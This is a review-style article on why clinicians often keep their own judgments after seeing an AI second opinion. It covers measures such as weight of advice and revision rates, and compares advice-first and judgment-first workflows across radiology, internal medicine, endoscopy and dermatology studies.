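# Why AI second opinions often fail to change expert decisions

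## What is an AI second opinion, and how is its influence measured?

An AI second opinion is advice that a computer system gives to a professional who has already reached a judgment on the same case. Most research on it with working experts comes from medicine, where software analyses a scan or tissue slide and points out any difference from the doctor's conclusion. The idea extends an older practice, common in several countries, of having a colleague read the same images again, because two readers who make mistakes on different cases should together miss less than either would alone. In practice, experts who have recorded an answer tend to keep it, even when the AI is right. Researchers have suggested causes including attachment to a first impression, discomfort with changing one's mind, and distrust of machines.

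*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) describes one such disagreement, from the Netherlands. A 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer had a chest X-ray to check how far the disease had spread, and the radiologist reported it as normal. Software that compares images with written reports then marked a spot in the upper right lung that the report did not mention. A CT scan confirmed that the spot was a metastasis.

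A radiologist who receives such a flag has to decide whether to reopen the case or let the report stand. Topff and colleagues ran the software retrospectively on 25,104 X-rays from two hospitals, and its findings differed from the report on 5,289 of them, about one in five. A radiologist working for the software's vendor dismissed all but 47 of these, at an average of three seconds each. The hospitals' own radiologists then confirmed 35 as missed findings that mattered for the patient. Dismissing most flags is therefore sensible, but a radiologist who does so may still miss a metastasis.

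### Before, during or after the judgment

In an AI-first workflow, the expert sees the AI's answer before the case or together with it. Advice can also arrive while the expert is still weighing possibilities. The expert may ask for the AI's answer when it seems useful, or see highlighted features of the case without a verdict. In a second-opinion workflow, the expert first records a provisional judgment, then sees the AI's advice and may revise. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the AI-first and second-opinion workflows in a study of veterinary radiologists, calling them the one-step and two-step workflows.

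Radiology has its own terms for this choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates detection software, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how manufacturers might test it. With a "second reader" product, clinicians read the images unaided and see the software's marks immediately afterwards. With a "concurrent" product, the marks are available throughout the reading, so the advice may come before or during the judgment, depending on when the clinician looks. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the AI products approved so far work as second readers.

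Research has leaned the other way. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, reviewed 105 articles and found 131 distinct sequences of interaction between person and AI. The AI's answer came first in 67 of them and followed the person's own prediction in 28. (The term "second opinion" also has another use in this literature. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, apply it to a further adviser, human or machine, whom the decision-maker hears in addition to the AI.)

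Institutions that put the advice last mostly want to protect the expert's independence. People's final judgments tend to stay too close to the value they start from, which psychologists call anchoring, so an expert who starts from the AI's answer may never move far from it. If the AI is wrong, both readings then contain the same error and the second reading adds nothing. Some evaluations take strict precautions against this. In a Welsh health service trial, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, pathologists completed their reports before anyone ran the software.

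A related fear is over-reliance, also called automation bias, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Five radiology societies list it as a threat to human oversight in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. They cite a mammography experiment in which even the most experienced readers did worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice seems to reduce over-reliance, but *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes that experts in such workflows also make less use of AI advice that is better than their own judgment.

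Responsibility and convenience both favour having the doctor judge first and the AI check afterwards. The doctor is responsible for the diagnosis either way, and a judgment recorded before any advice documents what the doctor concluded unaided. Topff and colleagues note that tools that run alongside the reader have often lengthened reading times, whereas a check after sign-off leaves the first reading undisturbed and sends back only the discrepant cases. However, the later check also moves some of the effort to a later stage. Fogliato and colleagues compare reopening a completed analysis to resuming an interrupted task, which itself takes mental effort.

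### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists were using judge-advisor experiments to study this sequence well before AI advice became common. In these experiments, one person (the "judge") estimates an unknown quantity, sees someone else's independent estimate, and then gives a final estimate. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* traces the framework to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). Studies of AI have adopted it almost unchanged. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated their confidence again.

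Recording a person's first estimate lets researchers see how the AI's advice influenced a single case. When the AI's answer appears at the outset, researchers have to infer what the person would have concluded alone, as *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) points out. They can still compare groups who worked with and without advice, but they cannot tell which individual answers the advice changed. This is probably why the second-opinion order is the usual one in experiments that measure whether people rely on AI when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 of these experiments, and 20 asked for the person's own answer first. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, so the measures are better established than the results for experts.

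Asking people to state a first answer may change the influence being measured, because they might treat later advice differently than if they only had a hunch. Himmelstein and Budescu study this question in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*. The problem matters less for second-opinion workflows, where recording a first answer is part of the working procedure as well as the experiment.

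### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a disease at 20%, the AI estimates it at 60%, and the doctor settles on 28%. The doctor has moved 8 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.2. The final estimate is a weighted average of the AI's estimate and the doctor's first one, 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the two initial estimates are equal, and it is unstable when they are close, because a tiny movement is then a large fraction of the gap.

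In experiments of this type the average weight commonly falls between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*. Whether that is too low depends on how good the adviser is, and under simple assumptions one can work out the right figure. If neither party errs systematically in one direction, and their errors are independent, the blend with the smallest expected squared error gives the advice a weight of

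V(expert) / (V(expert) + V(adviser))

where V is the variance of each party's errors. Two equally accurate parties should meet in the middle, at 0.5. A weight of 0.2 is right only if the adviser's error variance is four times the expert's. People who give their own opinion more weight than its accuracy justifies are engaging in egocentric discounting, and Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, is among the studies that found respondents favouring their own opinion over an adviser's.

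Averages can also be misleading. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a choice between declining the advice, adopting it whole and compromising. If five doctors each move a fifth of the way towards the AI's advice, their mean weight is 0.2. The mean is the same in another group of five if four keep their original judgment and one adopts the advice whole. The first group might not change any patient's treatment, while the second would probably change one patient's.

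### Revision rate

Many expert decisions are categorical, such as whether to recall a woman for tests or report a nodule. A change in an expert's estimate affects these decisions only if it crosses the threshold for action. If a clinic refers patients whose risk exceeds 30%, a doctor who raises a risk estimate from 20% to 28% after seeing the AI's advice has given it some weight but still wouldn't refer the patient. Studies of such decisions therefore measure the revision rate, the share of provisional judgments that experts change after seeing the advice.

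The revision rate can be calculated as a share of all judgments or only of those the AI disagrees with. Suppose experts make 1,000 judgments, the AI disagrees with 100 of them, and the experts change 20 of those. The revision rate is 2% of all judgments or 20% of disagreements. Raees and Papangelis describe a common measure, the "switch fraction", that uses all decisions. This measure can mislead because it also depends on how often the AI disagrees. If the AI disagreed only 50 times and the experts were just as open to persuasion, they would change 10 judgments and the overall rate would halve to 1%.

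Counting only disagreements removes that problem. It also excludes cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer to begin with, from which, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance. But this measure still counts an expert as unmoved if they keep their original answer with much less confidence and perhaps order another test.

### When a low revision rate is a failure

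A revision rate measures how much influence advice has, but not whether that influence is warranted. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues write in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* that a physician should change a wrong assessment when correct advice conflicts with it, and keep a correct assessment when the conflicting advice is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, one side of every disagreement must be right, so there are four possible outcomes, depending on which side is right and whether the physician revises. The table continues the example of 100 disagreements and 20 revisions, supposing that the AI was right in 60 of the disagreements.

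| | AI advice correct (60) | AI advice wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert accepts (20)** | Error corrected: 18 | Over-reliance: 2 |
| **Expert rejects (80)** | Under-reliance: 42 | Error avoided: 38 |

Under-reliance is the rejection of correct advice, and it is by far the larger problem in this example: the experts accepted only 18 of the 60 available corrections, or 30%. Suppose instead that the AI was right in only 20 of the 100 disagreements, and that the experts again accepted 18 correct pieces of advice and 2 wrong ones. The revision rate is still 20%, but the experts have now used the advice very well, accepting 90% of the available corrections and rejecting 78 of the 80 incorrect suggestions.

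Researchers therefore often report two rates instead of one. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that people accept when their own first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that they reject when their first answer was right. Raees and Papangelis found the first rate in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed and the second in 9. To calculate either rate, researchers must establish the correct answer independently of the expert and the AI, which is easy in a laboratory task with known answers but often difficult in a hospital.

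How often the AI is right when it disagrees with an expert varies widely between real applications. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software and the radiologists' reports differed in some respect on 546 of 650 scans, and the radiologist who adjudicated sided with the original report in all but two. By that standard, the ideal revision rate for these disagreements was below 0.5%, though a single adjudicator would miss any mistakes that he or she would also have made. The AI was right much more often in *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, a study of blood clots in the lungs that happen to be visible on heart scans. The software flagged clots in 17 scans whose reports appeared to mention none. On rereading, two of the reports did mention a clot, and 10 of the other 15 alerts were correct.

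The ideal rate also depends on the reader's experience. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, consultants disagreed with the AI on 319 readings, and the AI was right in 174 (55%). Junior residents disagreed with it on 838 readings, and it was right in 560 (67%). A consultant may revise less often than a junior resident because the consultant has fewer mistakes to correct.

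## Does advice have less influence when it comes after the expert's own judgment?

Experts might give the same advice little weight whenever it arrived, so a low revision rate does not prove that the advice came too late. To test the effect of order, researchers give two groups the same cases and the same AI. One group sees the AI's advice before judging each case, the other sees it afterward, and the researchers compare the groups' final answers. Two experiments with clinicians suggest different answers about how much late advice can achieve. Experiments with lay participants provide more evidence on whether order matters differently for correct and incorrect advice.

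### Radiologists who rarely revised

Fogliato and colleagues ran the earlier clinical experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists used the AI-first workflow. The other eight used the second-opinion workflow, in which they clicked a button to reveal the AI's output. The researchers favoured images on which earlier readers had disagreed. They counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it.

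The eight radiologists in the second-opinion group made 10,560 provisional judgments and changed 70 of them. That is about 5% of the judgments that differed from the AI's, fewer than the researchers had expected. In 47 of the 70 changes, the radiologist added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 the radiologist withdrew a finding that the AI had not flagged. Judging by the published percentages, these radiologists added roughly one in ten of the flagged findings they had missed, but withdrew only about one in forty of the unflagged findings they had marked. Part of the difference may be that a flag is easier to notice than the absence of one.

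After these changes, the second-opinion group had marked 65% of flagged findings as present, compared with 71% in the AI-first group. The 47 additions account for only about four points of that 65%, so this group had marked about 61% before seeing any flags. If the AI-first group would also have marked 61% unaided, early advice raised its figure by ten points, more than twice as much as late advice did. This estimate is rough because there was no group without AI, and the 65% and 71% each have a standard error of three points.

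The 60% threshold allows a sharper test. A finding with a score of 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one with 59%, but only the first is flagged. If radiologists mark findings much more often just above the threshold than just below it, the flag is the likely reason. Fogliato and colleagues fitted lines to the data and estimated that, at the threshold, the probability of a radiologist marking a finding rose by 0.24 in the AI-first group and by 0.11 in the second-opinion group. Some of the 0.11 may be an artifact of the line fitting, since this group changed so few answers. But both groups read the same images, so the difference between the two jumps is still informative.

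In the raw figures, radiologists who saw the AI's output first seem to have been more willing to mark a finding that the AI flagged and less willing to mark one that narrowly missed a flag. For findings that scored between 60% and 65%, the AI-first group marked 48% as present and the second-opinion group marked 40%. For findings that scored between 55% and 59%, the AI-first group marked 20% and the second-opinion group marked 25%.

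Order mattered much less for findings that would need immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first group marked it 67% of the time and the second-opinion group 65%. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more of their own effort into the urgent findings, though they added this comparison after seeing their results.

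Early advice had more influence, but it did little for accuracy. The AI was right on 94% of findings, the AI-first group on 91% and the second-opinion group on 90%. Overall accuracy is a crude measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. The share of marked findings that were actually present is more informative. It was 42% in the AI-first group and 39% in the second-opinion group, but chance could explain that difference too. One reason for the small gain is that the AI-first group also followed the AI more when it was wrong.

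Seeing the AI's advice first also made radiologists more likely to say they would consult a colleague when they disagreed with it. When they had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group said this in 11% of cases and the second-opinion group in 6%. The AI-first group also found the advice useful on 36% of images, compared with 17% in the second-opinion group. Both differences are imprecise because the study had so few participants.

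The second-opinion group had only eight radiologists, so one or two stubborn ones could have lowered the revision rate considerably. The participants also knew their answers would not affect any animal's treatment, and they worked from a single image without the patient's history. A radiologist responsible for the patient might look at the AI's output for longer.

### Physicians who revised more often

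Late advice had a larger effect in a trial with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave the physicians up to six written cases based on real patients and an assistant built on the language model GPT-4. In the AI-first workflow, 27 physicians pasted the case into the assistant and saw its suggested diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, then gave the assistant the case and their answers. It returned its own analysis and a synthesis that pointed out agreements and disagreements and commented on each diagnosis. The physicians then chose whether to revise their answers.

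Graders scored each answer on the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which workflow had produced it. The second-opinion group averaged 75% on its provisional answers, which served as the baseline without AI, and 82% after the advice. The AI-first group averaged 85%, and the assistant alone averaged 87%.

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but the trial cannot show that order is unimportant. The researchers had planned for enough cases to have just over an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, so they could easily have missed a real difference of three points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 1.7 points for the second-opinion workflow to a lead of 7.6 points for the AI-first workflow. A lead of 7.6 points would be larger than the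 whole gain that the second-opinion group made from the AI.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the second-opinion group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. This is the best evidence from physicians that early advice has more influence, but it has weaknesses. The score was a secondary outcome, and the researchers compared cases with a simple t-test, which does not account for each physician contributing several cases. They also randomised whole sessions of up to five people instead of individuals, and the groups ended up with different mixes of hospitals. One Boston hospital supplied 56% of the AI-first group and 35% of the second-opinion group. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory.

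Even so, physicians in the second-opinion group made considerable use of the advice, although it arrived after they had committed to their own answers. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases (36%) and worsened in 12 (8%). The number of cases with a perfect score on these parts rose from 61 to 88.

The contrast with the radiologists is partly due to what each study counted. Fogliato and colleagues' 5% is a share of individual findings, whereas Everett and colleagues counted whole cases, each with several parts that a physician could change. The eight radiologists read 320 images between them, so their 70 changes could have affected up to 22% of images. That is still well below the 44% of cases in which the physicians' scores changed, and some physicians will have made changes that didn't affect the score.

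The rest of the contrast could have several causes. The assistant commented on the physician's own reasoning, while the radiologists saw only flags and percentages. The physicians also had to decide explicitly whether to revise, and they averaged more than eleven minutes per case. The order also changed the advice itself, because the assistant's supposedly independent analysis often echoed the answers the physician had just entered.

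### Committing first as protection against wrong advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people rely too much on an AI's advice less often when they make their own decision before seeing it. They treat this as a "cognitive forcing function", a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, intuitive thinking and makes a person reason about the case. Medicine already uses such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs. They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals.

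Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately accepted it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with the forcing designs. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

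Accuracy across all meals barely changed, from 56% with immediate advice to 57% with forcing. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. The designs therefore reduced over-reliance but caused some under-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs and reported them together, so it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from answering first. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

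Delaying advice helps only if people still over-rely on it less in their final answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people who judged criminal cases. Participants read witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. When giving their own judgment, 66% of people who had not yet seen the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who had.

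The people who had judged first lost most of their advantage once they saw the AI's wrong answer. With that answer in view, 43% of them and 34% of the AI-first group were right, a difference that chance could explain. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. With the AI's answers on screen, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the AI-first group were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

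Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who had judged first ended up with the AI's answer, 32 kept or reached the right one, and the other 32 settled on "medium". Wrong advice seems to have done harm mainly by making people unsure.

The screen design may also have given the late advice extra influence. Agudo and colleagues asked participants to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, so anyone who wanted to keep a different answer had to reject the AI's and re-enter their own. People would probably have changed their answers less if their first judgment had stood unless they changed it. The results still show that people can give up a correct answer they have already committed to after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

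Earlier experiments in which laypeople predicted defendants' behaviour don't settle the question either. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen (2019) found that people predicted slightly better when they committed to their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's recommendation than when they saw it first. A 2021 study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton detected no difference between the two orders.

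### Correct advice that arrives late

In Joaquin's (2023) master's thesis, *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, 183 people received some training and then rated start-up companies' chances of success from 0% to 100%. Participants were told that the AI's advice was 80% accurate, but it was always correct, so giving it less weight would make their estimates less accurate.

People without advice missed the correct value by an average of 20.7 percentage points. Those who saw the advice together with the company's profile missed by 12.7, and those who saw it after making a first estimate missed by 18.6. Late advice reduced the error by about a quarter as much as early advice did, and its effect was too small to distinguish from no effect.

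Joaquin reviews studies with human advisers and points out that they do not always find this pattern. Koehler and Beauregard (2006) asked people for the years of historical events, and those who saw another person's estimate before making their own ended up closer to it than those who saw it afterward. Rader and colleagues (2015) asked people to guess ages from photographs. When the advice was close to what most people would have said anyway, those who saw it first ended up further from it than those who had already made a guess. Rader and colleagues suggest that people who saw the advice first used it as a reference point, asked themselves whether the true age was higher or lower, and moved away from it. But when the advice was extreme, seeing it first did pull estimates closer.

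A face-matching experiment also raises doubts about whether advice has less influence when it comes after a person's own judgment. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one part, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

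When the AI disagreed, participants switched 44% of the time, far more often than the radiologists did. They accepted its answer in 59% of disagreements when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice, which suggests that some accepted the AI's answer without being convinced.

In a study by Kokje and colleagues, people who judged first agreed with the AI more often across all pairs than people who always saw its advice. The researchers nonetheless conclude that people follow the AI less once they have formed a contrary opinion, because they found lower agreement with advice that appeared after a first answer. That comparison is uneven because people who judged first saw advice only when they disagreed with the AI, while the others also saw it on easy pairs, where nearly everyone would have given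 the AI's answer anyway. A message that appears only after a disagreement may prompt a closer look than an answer that is always on the screen.

A weakness of such a system is that it doesn't prompt people to look again when they make the same mistake as the AI. Participants' first answers matched the AI's on 26% of the pairs it got wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who judged first (93.2%) and those who saw the AI's answer immediately (92.3%).

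In a separate experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people call up the AI's answer whenever they wanted it. Participants did so on 27% of pairs and tended to follow the answer they saw. On the other pairs, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed correct advice, so overall accuracy again stayed about the same.

### Weighing the two effects

Four of these experiments allow a comparison of final answers when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The row for Fogliato and colleagues covers only findings that radiologists usually agree on, because the correct answer is most certain for those findings. The row for Buçinca and colleagues combines all three forcing designs.

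| | Participants | AI correct: advice first | AI correct: judgment first | AI wrong: advice first | AI wrong: judgment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 radiologists | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 laypeople | about 72% | about 67% | 8% | 27% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 laypeople | – | – | 34% | 43% |
| Kokje and colleagues, disagreement-only advice | 86 laypeople | 94% | 96% | 72% | 62% |

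In the first two rows, judging first costs some accuracy when the AI is right and gains some when it is wrong. The net effect then depends on how often the AI is right:

net gain from judging first = (1 − a) × w − a × c

Judging first gains w points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and loses c points when it is right. If a is the AI's accuracy, the gains and losses cancel out when a = w / (w + c). With the radiologists' figures, w is 4 and c is 2, so judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 67% of the time. With Buçinca and colleagues' figures, the threshold is about 79%. These thresholds are only illustrative, since the estimates are uncertain and the formula treats all errors as equally serious. But they help explain why a large reduction in over-reliance can leave overall accuracy unchanged, and why judging first becomes less useful as the AI improves.

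For lay participants, the case for judging first rests on situations where the advice is wrong, and even that evidence conflicts. Buçinca and colleagues found a clear benefit, while Agudo and colleagues found one that faded once people saw the AI's answer. Kokje and colleagues found the opposite, though each of their participants saw only three wrong AI answers per condition. When the advice was correct, Joaquin found a substantial loss from giving it late, but the face-matching participants used it slightly better when it followed their own answer.

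There is less evidence from experts, but it more consistently suggests that early advice has more influence. The radiologists followed flags more often when they saw them from the start, and the physicians did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the assistant's advice came first. Everett and colleagues did not separate correct from incorrect advice, but their assistant scored 87% alone, so most of its advice must have been good and their result mainly concerns the use of correct advice. It is much less certain whether judging first protects experts from wrong advice, because the only direct comparison is the radiologists' 66% against 62%, and the standard error of the first figure alone is four points.

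## How often do experts revise, and who revises least?

The veterinary radiologists changed about 5% of the judgments that differed from the AI's, which is at the low end of a wide range. In other studies where clinicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, they switched to it in 11% to 79% of disagreements. Confidence explains some of this variation, and seniority explains less than researchers often assume. The largest differences are between studies, and they may depend more on how researchers set up the second look than on which experts took part.

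### Revision in endoscopy

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest revision rate. Thirteen doctors, from junior residents to professors, judged whether each of 100 ear images showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a different order, with the AI's answer available. The AI was right on 95 of the images, while the doctors had been right 64% of the time on their own.

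The doctors' first answers differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments, and the doctors accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these (79.2%). Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and 31.7% of those where they rejected it. The second figure suggests some skill in choosing which advice to reject. The published counts imply that the AI was right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements, and doctors who had picked at random which first answers to keep would have been right less than one time in ten.

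Across the study, the doctors corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the first answer had matched the AI's, so the AI's advice is an unlikely cause. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to the ordinary variation between two readings of the same image. That variation probably inflated the acceptance rate too, because some doctors would have switched to the AI's answer on a second reading even without seeing it. After three months, few doctors can have remembered their first answers, so the study measures how two readings differ, which is not quite the same as how often doctors knowingly change their minds.

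Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, found that 21 endoscopists revised their judgments at a high rate. They watched 504 videos of growths in the bowel and judged whether each was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. At least two weeks later, they watched the videos again with the AI's running diagnosis on the screen, and about two-thirds of their initial disagreements with the AI disappeared.

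These endoscopists could partly tell good advice from bad. The AI's advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.5 when it was right and cut those odds by nearly half when it was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, their overall accuracy rose from 77% to 80%.

Endoscopists revised much less often in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025). The study concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists judged videos first without AI and then with it, with no waiting period between the rounds. They disregarded correct AI advice and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases (165 of 1,034).

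That 16% is a share of all assessments, and the endoscopists got most of those right unaided. A more useful figure, which can be calculated from the table of decision changes, is how often they revised when the AI disagreed with them. In 240 assessments the endoscopist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the endoscopists corrected 86 of these errors (36%). In another 70 the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and they abandoned 20 correct answers (29%). Overall, they revised their decision in 106 of these 310 disagreements (34%).

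According to the same table, endoscopists changed 31 of 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, or about 4%. The study's abstract gives the figure as 9%, but that is the share of all the changes they made. When Roser and colleagues asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, many could not give a specific reason and said that its answer "did not feel right".

### Two dermatology studies with very different rates

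Dermatologists have revised their answers at both moderate and very low rates on much the same task. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020), 12 dermatologists each classified 100 skin images as melanoma or harmless mole. In a later survey, they saw each image again with their own first answer and the AI's answer and confidence. When the AI had disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time.

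Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's advice. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). By these counts, they were no more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice, although another measure in the study showed slightly stronger reliance on correct advice. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point.

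| | Clinicians | When they saw the AI's answer | Disagreements in which they adopted it | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 13 ear doctors | Three months later | 79% | about 85% | 25–33% |
| Reverberi and colleagues | 21 endoscopists | At least two weeks later | about two-thirds | – | – |
| Maron and colleagues | 12 dermatologists | In a later survey, with their own first answer | 43% | 46% | 39% |
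| Roser and colleagues | 22 endoscopists | In a second round, with no waiting period | 34% | 36% | 29% |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | In the second step of the same task | 11% | 10% | 14% |

The AI was right in about 71% of disagreements in both dermatology studies, so its accuracy cannot explain why one group switched four times as often as the other. The 12 dermatologists in the earlier study had some reason to take the AI seriously, because they had co-written the paper, knew how accurate the AI was, and received their results after the first AI-assisted survey. Their switching rate rose from 38% in that survey to 49% in the next, although with so few participants the rise could be due to chance.

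### Do more experienced clinicians revise less?

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises the usual view in earlier research, that experts rely on AI too little and novices too much. The ear study seems to fit this view. Professors accepted the AI's answer in 65.8% of disagreements, compared with 79.7% for junior residents and 84.0% for senior residents. The professors began as the most accurate group but ended with 89.7% of their diagnoses correct, behind the senior residents' 93.8%.

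But the professors also had more reason to reject the AI's advice. The published counts imply that the AI was right in about 81% of its disagreements with professors and about 91% of its disagreements with junior residents. When the advice was correct, the professors accepted roughly 78% of it and the junior residents roughly 83%, a much smaller gap than in the overall rates. When it was wrong, the professors accepted only 2 of about 14 suggestions, while the junior residents accepted 9 of about 20. The study included only three professors, so one unusual professor could have changed any of the professors' figures.

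In the Barrett's study, experts corrected 16 of the 57 errors they made where the AI was right (28%), and non-experts corrected 70 of 183 (38%). The study had only four experts, and chance could explain the difference. When they were right and the AI was wrong, experts switched to the wrong answer 28% of the time and non-experts 29%.

Roser and colleagues nonetheless think experts are reluctant to trust AI. They note that experts were significantly more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one when the AI was right. This finding is based on five changes by experts, in cases where the expert and the AI initially agreed. An expert who abandons an answer that the AI supports might distrust the AI, but might equally have had second thoughts about the video.

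Two larger skin studies found wider gaps. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 clinicians from 41 countries chose between seven diagnoses, first without AI support and then with it. Those with less than a year's experience changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, and those with more than ten years' changed 14.7%. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 37 readers diagnosed photographs covering 128 skin conditions. Generalists changed 28.6% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's suggestions, compared with 12.9% for dermatology specialists and trainees. Both studies count changes as a share of all cases, so part of each gap may come from experts having fewer errors to correct.

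Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026). Ten of the studies examined how expertise affects clinicians' responses to AI advice. Five of the ten, including those by Tschandl and by Küper, found that experts followed the advice less, and the other five found no clear relationship.

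Studies also disagree on whether seniority protects clinicians from wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, advanced residents had about 90% lower odds than beginners of following an incorrect AI estimate. By contrast, Reverberi and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced experts' accuracy more than non-experts'. They attribute this to caution, because the experts were more willing to accept a mistaken warning of an adenoma, and missing an adenoma is usually worse than removing a harmless growth.

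Experience may not predict how much clinicians benefit from AI either. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who improved.

Their study also explains how researchers can mistakenly conclude that weaker readers gain most. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of cases will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without AI. If researchers use those cases to measure both the radiologist's skill and the improvement, luck alone produces a link between low skill and large gains. Yu and colleagues found a strong link when they did this with their data. When they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the link was no longer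 statistically significant.

### Confidence and difficult cases

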